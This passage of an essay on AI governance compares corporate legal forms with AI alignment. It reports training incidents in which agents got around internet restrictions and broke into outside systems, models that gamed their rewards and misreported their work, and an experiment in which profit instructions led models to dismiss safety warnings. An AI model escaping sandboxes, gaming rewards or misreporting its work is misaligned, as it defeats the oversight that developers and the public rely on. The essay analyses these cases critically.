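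The September pause was broader. An agent in training had got around restrictions on internet access and used a public chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, whereas in July agents were active for more than a week before the decisive alert. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the training run, so faster detection did not guarantee an equally fast response. Its August rules required staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, though this incident may not have fallen into that category.

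OpenAI then stopped most training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found several, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October. The pause was useful because the company looked for weaknesses beyond the one it already knew about.

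Anthropic slowed some work well before its incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Most of these transfers had finished by early summer, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported them alongside the August pauses, which could suggest that the incidents caused them.

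The earlier date makes the transfers better evidence of voluntary caution, because no scandal had forced them. But caution also served commercial interests. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model partly to protect its technology from theft, which a company with no social mission would also want to prevent.

### What restraint cost

None of the companies has given a dollar figure for the cost of a pause. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it checks. If running a group of agents costs $100 million, monitoring them costs roughly another $20 million. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run a fifth more agents for the same money, an advantage that would continue after the pause ended.

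It is harder to judge what OpenAI gave up by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding work without help, but worse at asking permission and at telling users truthfully what it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model trained to stay within limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

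Those faults would have hurt paying customers as well as outsiders. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI exercised restraint, but this case does not show what it would do with a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

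Anthropic's employees have an unusually large personal stake in whether the company delays a risky model. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost them about $2.3 billion. Legal experts quoted in the article expected stock-market pressure to complicate such decisions.

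Less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the release of its next model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news. Investors may have approved of the caution, or concluded that the model must be very powerful, but one rise is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay long enough to reduce profits. Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from AI safety campaigners at the time, so it had its reputation to consider.

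### The companies with ordinary shareholders

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are ordinary Delaware companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta. Neither company has a foundation or trust that elects directors to protect a safety mission.

Meta and Google have each delayed or limited the release of a model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns for Meta's delay of a Muse model. Google restricted access to its Gemini 4 Argon model at first, according to Business Today, though companies also launch products gradually for commercial reasons. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace. The companies therefore differed more clearly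 in what their leaders recommended than in whether they ever delayed a model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up the form that OpenAI's business and Anthropic now use. It began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, and had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its public mission, in an earlier version of the case he lost in 2026. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026.

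xAI's most prominent failure that year was of a different kind. Users of its chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real women and of children, and in January the company restricted the feature after an international outcry. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. The company acted only after the harm was widespread and visible, but the case cannot show that dropping benefit status caused the delay. Musk controlled xAI both before and after the change, and the status would have given the people in the images no right to sue its directors.

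A shorter list of reported escapes does not show that Google, Meta or xAI is safer. Anthropic found its July incidents only after searching for them, so a company that searched less would have fewer to report. A company can also find incidents and keep them private.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, moved staff to security and published long reports within weeks of each other. Nolan (2026) called them bitter rivals, and Anthropic revealed its pause after OpenAI did. They may have been responding to the same danger, to each other or to the same journalists. California's nonprofit and for-profit hospitals also behaved alike when they faced the same new payments.

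Five companies are too few to separate these explanations. Each control arrangement has only one or two examples, and the companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company concerned with safety, and would probably have hired cautious people under any legal form. Alphabet and Meta can use advertising revenue to pay for a delay, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on selling AI.

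### Rules that apply across forms

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that one company's restraint is not enough. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way for developers to slow down together. Legality matters here because competitors that agree to hold back products can break competition law. OpenAI has asked for rules that cover the whole industry. Such rules would put a careful company at less of a disadvantage, but critics cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* argue that the two companies favour regulations that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

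The broadest American agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, and its terms are the same for a foundation-controlled company as for ordinary shareholder companies. The government also reviews some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI voluntarily submitted Astra. The White House has not published the terms of these reviews.

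Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers. Auditors could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as OpenAI's claim that it fixed the weaknesses METR and Redwood found. Unlike a voluntary accord, the law also binds companies whose managers have lost interest in safety. Its value will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and, as in logging, on who pays them.

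The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand information, test a model, and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The rules apply to anyone who supplies a model in Europe, whether a company or a charity.

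Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the Act. A larger gap is that most of the Act's duties concern models on the market, while the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for OpenAI's internal research. A company can therefore do serious damage with a model before the Act fully applies to it.

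The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and competition, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC's powers depend on legal form. They cover corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which excludes most genuine charities. They cover OpenAI's business because it is now a public benefit corporation. If OpenAI had remained a pure nonprofit, its lawyers could have argued that the FTC had no authority over it, even if OpenAI's agents had broken into the same computers.

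## How far the lessons carry over to AI

Lessons from logging and banking might help to predict how the companies that build AI will behave, since they also have boards, investors and competitors. The lessons might also help to predict what an AI system will do when someone gives it a goal. Each use needs its own test, because a law that restrains a bank's directors may have no effect on a computer program.

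### Logging, finance and AI compared

How well outside rules work depends on the industry as well as on who owns the companies. The table compares five conditions that made harm easier or harder to control.

| Condition | Logging | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the harm? | Usually, because anyone can count stumps | Often only when a lender is failing | Seldom, unless a victim notices or the developer reports it |
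| Is it reversible? | Forests regrow, but ancient trees are gone for good | Mostly, with public money | Small incidents are; the worst might not be |
| Can rules wait for a first disaster? | Yes, at the cost of some old forest | They usually have | Only for harms that people can repair |
| How much capital does a competitor need? | Millions of dollars | Mutuals can build it up over decades | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
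| Do rivals punish restraint? | Mildly | Strongly during a boom | Strongly, according to the companies |

AI differs most from logging. An owner who leaves a redwood standing postpones the income from it, but still has the tree the next year, and it has grown. An AI company that holds back a model for a year may lose the income altogether if a competitor releases a better one in the meantime. Pacific Lumber's old managers lost control because a bidder wanted the company's trees, not because a competitor logged faster.

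Finance is a closer match to AI because lenders, like AI developers, can hide their risks and lose customers to competitors who take more risk. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) warns AI regulators to learn from how slowly bank regulators reacted to mortgage-backed derivatives before the financial crisis. But most bank rules were written after a disaster, which would be too late if an AI accident were irreversible.

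The AI column covers very different harms. A customer who gets the wrong refund from a chatbot can see the mistake and complain, and regulators can wait for a pattern to emerge. The comparison is worrying mainly for severe harms that begin inside a developer's own computers. Hugging Face noticed the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026, but usually nobody outside the developer can observe a training run.

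### Letting the whole world buy shares

The need for capital is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He would leave AGI development to one or more companies, under government rules, and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom thinks this roughly describes the present arrangement, so his paper is partly an argument against nationalising AI.

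He gives three reasons. Property law is old and well tested, unlike any institution governments might invent for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the companies, and might make rival states a little less eager to race against them. The model needs no treaty, so it could start at once.

Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. For an American national project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none.

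That comparison is more convincing for money than for power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and could go to founders and other key parties. With Anthropic's listing, for example, the public can buy shares but the founders keep control. Bostrom adds that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. Under Delaware law, they would first have to buy enough shares.

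Wide ownership might still make a company more careful. Suppose releasing a risky model would earn $800 billion. If eight billion people owned equal shares, each would gain $100, and few would accept even a small chance of catastrophe for that. Someone with 1% of the company would gain $8 billion and might decide differently. Bostrom also argues that AGI could affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they would care about more than their returns. But the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and small shareholders often ignore harm because they know their votes will not change the result.

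The most serious objection is that the model gives a stake in the companies' profits to people who ought to restrain them. Bostrom wants political and business leaders to invest so that they will oppose confiscation. But they would have the same reason to oppose a safety rule that halved the share price. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac showed how well private owners with political allies can resist supervision.

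Bostrom responds by comparing his model with the realistic alternatives. In a government project, officials alone decide what to build, while under his model the company and the government each have something like a veto. Two vetoes are safer than one if the holders judge independently, but their judgment becomes less independent as more officials buy shares in the company.

Open investment alone does not stop a company that shows restraint from losing out to competitors. Bostrom acknowledges that if one company refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it. In a version with a single company, the government would help that company buy or block its competitors, which would give it time to pause. This version would also concentrate enormous power in one place. Bostrom does not choose between the versions.

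He also concedes that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which depends on commanders in the field, and suggests placing government representatives inside the company. The result would depend heavily on who the representatives were, as it did at Spain's cajas.

### Safety work as a business

Many organisations that study AI's dangers are nonprofits, and some of their supporters think too many are. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* argues that every organisation drifts towards whatever its funders reward, so founders should ask which source of money best matches the good they want to do.

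Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable donations, thinks it is often better to rely on paying customers than on donors. A company can sell shares and reinvest its revenue, so it can grow much larger than a nonprofit. It learns within days whether customers want its product, while a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months for donors' next decision. It can also attract staff by offering them shares. Manifund does not claim that profit proves a company is useful, and notes that companies can also make money by selling addictive products or by harming outsiders, as polluters do. Manifund is a nonprofit, but it supports itself mostly through a 5% fee on donations.

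Its treatment of tax is less convincing. At a tax rate of 37%, a donor who gives pre-tax income can give 59% more than she could after tax. Manifund says an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would be worth far more. If the organisation otherwise stayed the same size, that chance would raise its expected size by 90%. The company would therefore do better on average, but nine times out of ten the founder would have been better off with the deduction.

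Carol, the essay's main author, also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a grantmaker at the philanthropic organisation Longview objected that the essay understated the drawbacks of for-profits. The grantmaker expected donations to become much more plentiful, which would make this an unusually good time to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol doubted that money was the main limit, because grantmakers may be afraid of funding harmful or low-quality projects, and more money would not remove that fear.

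They also disagreed about pay. One of Carol's colleagues argued that shares reward the people who make an organisation succeed and let them fund the next one. The grantmaker replied that chief executives' pay is a poor measure of who contributed what, and that company boards mainly judge contributions to profit.

*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* puts more weight on fear of losses. It argues that companies improve safety mostly when lawsuits, fines or nervous investors make poor safety expensive, and rarely for ethical reasons. Character.AI, for example, announced new safety features after bereaved families sued it. Cybersecurity became a large industry once break-ins became costly, and the essay predicts that AI safety will too.

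The parallel works best when the buyer of protection is also the victim. A bank buys security software because a break-in would cost the bank money. An AI accident could cost outsiders far more than the developer could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It would pay at most $1 billion for a tool that eliminated the risk, even though the tool would be worth $100 billion to society as a whole. The owners of a thrift with little capital had the same reason to neglect the losses they would leave to others.

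The essay repeats two other objections. Kat Woods argues that customers usually want their own lives to improve, so a company may move quickly in the wrong direction. Marius Hobbhahn fears that founders will find it easy to justify each small compromise. The essay replies by citing Anthropic's refusal to remove safeguards at the US government's demand, despite a $200 million contract. That is some evidence, though the contract is small beside Anthropic's computing commitments of at least $600 billion. Its author also hopes that good policy will make safety profitable, but then the market depends on the rules it was supposed to improve on.

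Manifund would leave some work to nonprofits, including research for publication, public advocacy and monitoring AI companies. It advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those beneficiaries can pay. An AI company, for example, can pay for a tool that catches its agents' mistakes. But preventing a catastrophe benefits nearly everyone, including people who pay nothing, so customers are unlikely to fund enough of it.

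### Turning AI companies into nonprofits

By contrast, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment, or making AI systems do what people want, is unlikely to succeed in an economy that pursues endless growth. Companies racing for profit, it argues, will build AI that serves growth too.

Post-growth economists want rich countries to pursue human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a larger GDP. Some propose converting the main AI laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits with a social purpose. They would also cap the energy or computing power that AI uses, and favour tools that people control rather than agents that act alone.

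In their view, an AI system should *satisfice*, or reach an adequate level on several measures at once without pushing any of them to an extreme. They want to avoid the danger in Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything into paperclips, including people. An AI that had to meet everyone's needs without exceeding environmental limits would have less reason to do anything so extreme, though someone would still have to choose the limits and measure them.

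O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that cooperatives and not-for-profit businesses meet people's real needs better than shareholder-owned companies do. The differences between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and nursing homes also favor nonprofits, but they are modest, and the cajas are a reason not to expect too much from changing an organization's form.

Funding is a harder problem. The donations OpenAI received as a nonprofit were a tiny fraction of what developers now spend. A converted laboratory that sold no shares would need government funding, or it would fall behind laboratories with investors. Conversion in one country would also leave companies elsewhere free to continue.

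The paper's wider programme addresses part of this. If every laboratory converted at once, none would have a for-profit competitor to copy. This matters because Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals were more responsive to financial incentives when they had for-profit neighbours. Limits on computing would also reduce the capital each laboratory needed. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that giving ownership to the staff alone is flawed, since AI affects all of humanity, and they consider nationalisation or an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

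Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could form quickly, prevent theft of its models or keep up with companies. The laboratory would also still have competitors unless countries agreed to ban them. Timing makes these doubts more serious, because O'Neill and colleagues warn that AGI is coming and that society is dangerously unprepared, but their solution requires countries to change the goals of their economies first. A government could cap computing sooner, because it could do so without converting any company.

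### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Designers of AI systems, like employers, have trouble specifying everything they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goal that designers give an AI with a contract between an employer and a worker. Designers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores each result. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to collect points by circling the same targets and never finished the race.

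Nobody can write a perfect contract, which would state what the worker should do and what she would earn in every possible situation. People fail to foresee some situations, find others too expensive to describe, and leave out matters that no court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

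They illustrate this with a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody leaves a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't include vases. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed.

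Penalizing the robot for breaking vases would solve only that case, and a general order to disturb nothing would fail too. If the boxes contained medicine for injured patients, most people would want the robot to break the vase and hurry, though they might not if the vase were sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn, and to count that against an action. One worry is that such a system would learn to hide its actions. The system they describe would be hard to build, but it would work more like a conscience, considering how people would judge an action whether or not anyone was watching.

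As another remedy, economists suggest weakening the reward for whatever is easiest to measure. Suppose a self-driving car earns 3 points for each minute it saves and loses an average of 4 points for discourteous driving, which its sensors detect unreliably. Cutting into a queue saves two minutes and earns 6 points, so the car cuts in. If each minute earned only 1 point, cutting in would earn 2 points and lose 4, so the car would wait, but its journeys would be slower.

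The nondistribution constraint similarly weakens a reward for people. As with the car, this protects quality only if something else still rewards quality.

When a contract has many gaps, an employer can also sell the business to the worker, who then bears the consequences of her decisions. The equivalent for an AI system would be to reward it for the company's overall results as well as for its own task. A program that labels photographs could lose points when an offensive label drove away users or advertisers. That would align the program more closely with the company, but owners often ignore harm to outsiders. Pacific Lumber's new owners cut the redwoods, and a system aligned with them would have done the same.

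Later work extends the comparison to companies and their directors. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a case of the principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent who may not act in her interests. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Roberto Tallarita's view that alignment is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance".

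### Companies as "slow AIs"

Some writers go further and describe companies as existing AI systems. The novelist Charlie Stross called them "slow AIs" in a 2017 talk. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) summarises his view that companies show what happens when people build machines that put one kind of growth above every moral concern. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reports that Stross wants economists and technologists to use companies as a template for thinking about AI.

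Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* makes a similar comparison but gives companies more credit. It says profit-seeking firms have broadly added a lot of value to the world, though they harm people in important cases and are very good at getting what they need.

The comparison between companies and AI may not explain much. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) responds to an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who likened superintelligent AI to runaway capitalism. It agrees that both pursue a goal while ignoring much of what people value, but points out that evolution and electoral politics do so too. A trait that companies share with evolution is too general to support detailed predictions about AI.

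O'Reilly notes that executives and directors are supposed to restrain a company, but many receive stock options that make them richer when the share price rises. These human overseers have, in his words, "the same reward function as the machine". This suggests that an AI monitor would be a weak check if its developers had rewarded it in training for the same results as the system it watched.

### Two agents with different instructions

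A regulated for-profit company resembles an AI system with a measurable goal and a list of prohibitions, while a nonprofit resembles one with a broad purpose that is hard to measure.

A magazine uses an AI agent to answer 100 subscribers who each pay $10 a month and want to cancel. The publisher tells the agent to raise revenue but forbids it to lie, offer discounts above 20%, or charge anyone who has completed a cancellation.

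| What the agent could do | Subscribers who stay another month | Revenue | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel at once | 0 | $0 | Yes |
| Offer 20% off, then cancel on request | 30 | $240 | Yes |
| Require a long form and two confirmations | 60 | $600 | Yes |
| Claim that nobody can cancel | 95 | $950 | No |

The agent chooses the long form. If the publisher limits the form to one page, the agent may take a week to send it. Each new rule stops one trick but leaves the agent with the same reason to find another. A more capable agent may be worse because it finds more gaps in the rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who found that more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed measure while doing worse at what the designers wanted.

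Now suppose the publisher tells the agent only to serve subscribers' interests. It cancels all 100 subscriptions promptly. Then it notices that 25 other subscribers have not opened the magazine for months and cancels theirs too, although some of them were saving the issues for a holiday. It could also help a subscriber who is short of money by registering her as a student, which would be unfair to everyone who pays full price.

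The publisher would struggle to prove that this agent had disobeyed, because almost any action could serve somebody's interests. It is hard to show that OpenAI's directors have violated its mission for the same reason, because the mission is so broad. If the publisher instead trains the agent on subscribers' satisfaction ratings, the agent again has a measurable goal and may learn to flatter people. Charities that depend on donations can similarly learn to please donors instead of the people they serve.

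*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested the effect of profit instructions on eight AI models, each acting as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, one model read a report containing an ambiguous warning, along with a reassuring comment from a company expert. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The study ran every model both with and without an extra paragraph telling it that its main objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should neither raise routine matters nor miss serious risks.

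Across 3,600 trials, the profit instruction made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the warning. The share of cases in which the models recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Their written reasoning still mentioned the risk in more than 99% of cases, so they had not overlooked it. A version that spelled out the consequences of missing a hazard made the drop in recommendations to tell the board smaller but did not eliminate it.

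OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 points more likely to dismiss warnings, while three models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell to about 3 points when it reasoned for longer. No model ignored an obvious emergency under either instruction.

According to So, the models were not simply doing as they were told, because an equally forceful instruction to put safety first did not shift their judgements. Models given instructions that combined profit with safety, or mentioned stakeholders, were still 6.4 points more likely to dismiss warnings, though this result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. These instructions are the experiment's nearest equivalents to a public benefit corporation's charter, and they did not clearly solve the problem.

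The result concerns the instruction rather than the owner. A nonprofit hospital could expect much the same behaviour if it told its AI assistant to maximise the hospital's surplus, and a company could avoid some of that behaviour by changing one paragraph of the instruction.

### What companies have that AI agents lack

Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, which gives companies a safeguard they never had to design. Suppose a fraud needs 100 employees, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is more than 99%. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead and all react alike, the chance of any objection is still only about 5%. Real employees influence one another, and real copies may receive different information, so the real difference is smaller. But replacing staff with copies of a single model could remove that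 safeguard.

Like employees, an AI model can refuse instructions if its developers have trained it to, but its refusals then depend on the company it might need to resist. Employees bring consciences and reputations from outside the company and have their own interests, which is why OpenAI's staff could overrule its board in 2023.

Companies also act at human speed. Pacific Lumber had to file a plan and send people into the forest, which gave its opponents time to go to court. An AI agent can take thousands of actions before a manager reads the first alert. The people in charge may then have the right to decide, which economists call formal authority, but lack effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest applying this distinction to AI, since a person with an off switch also needs to know when to press it.

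Finally, courts can fine a company, freeze its assets or order its directors to stop an activity. An AI agent has no money of its own, so courts have to pursue the people or companies behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities for AI agents, called A-corps, that could have their assets confiscated or be dissolved. A deceptive AI could behave well while it gathered resources and then misuse them, but the paper argues that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways. That is a reasonable argument for keeping records of what agents own, but the threat of confiscation will deter an agent only if it cares about keeping its assets.

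One large advantage of AI systems over companies is that researchers can test them repeatedly under controlled conditions. Nobody can rerun Pacific Lumber's history with a different owner, but repeating all 3,600 trials would cost about $123 by So's estimate. The experiment used a fictional company and one document at a time, a much simpler setting than those in which businesses now use these models.
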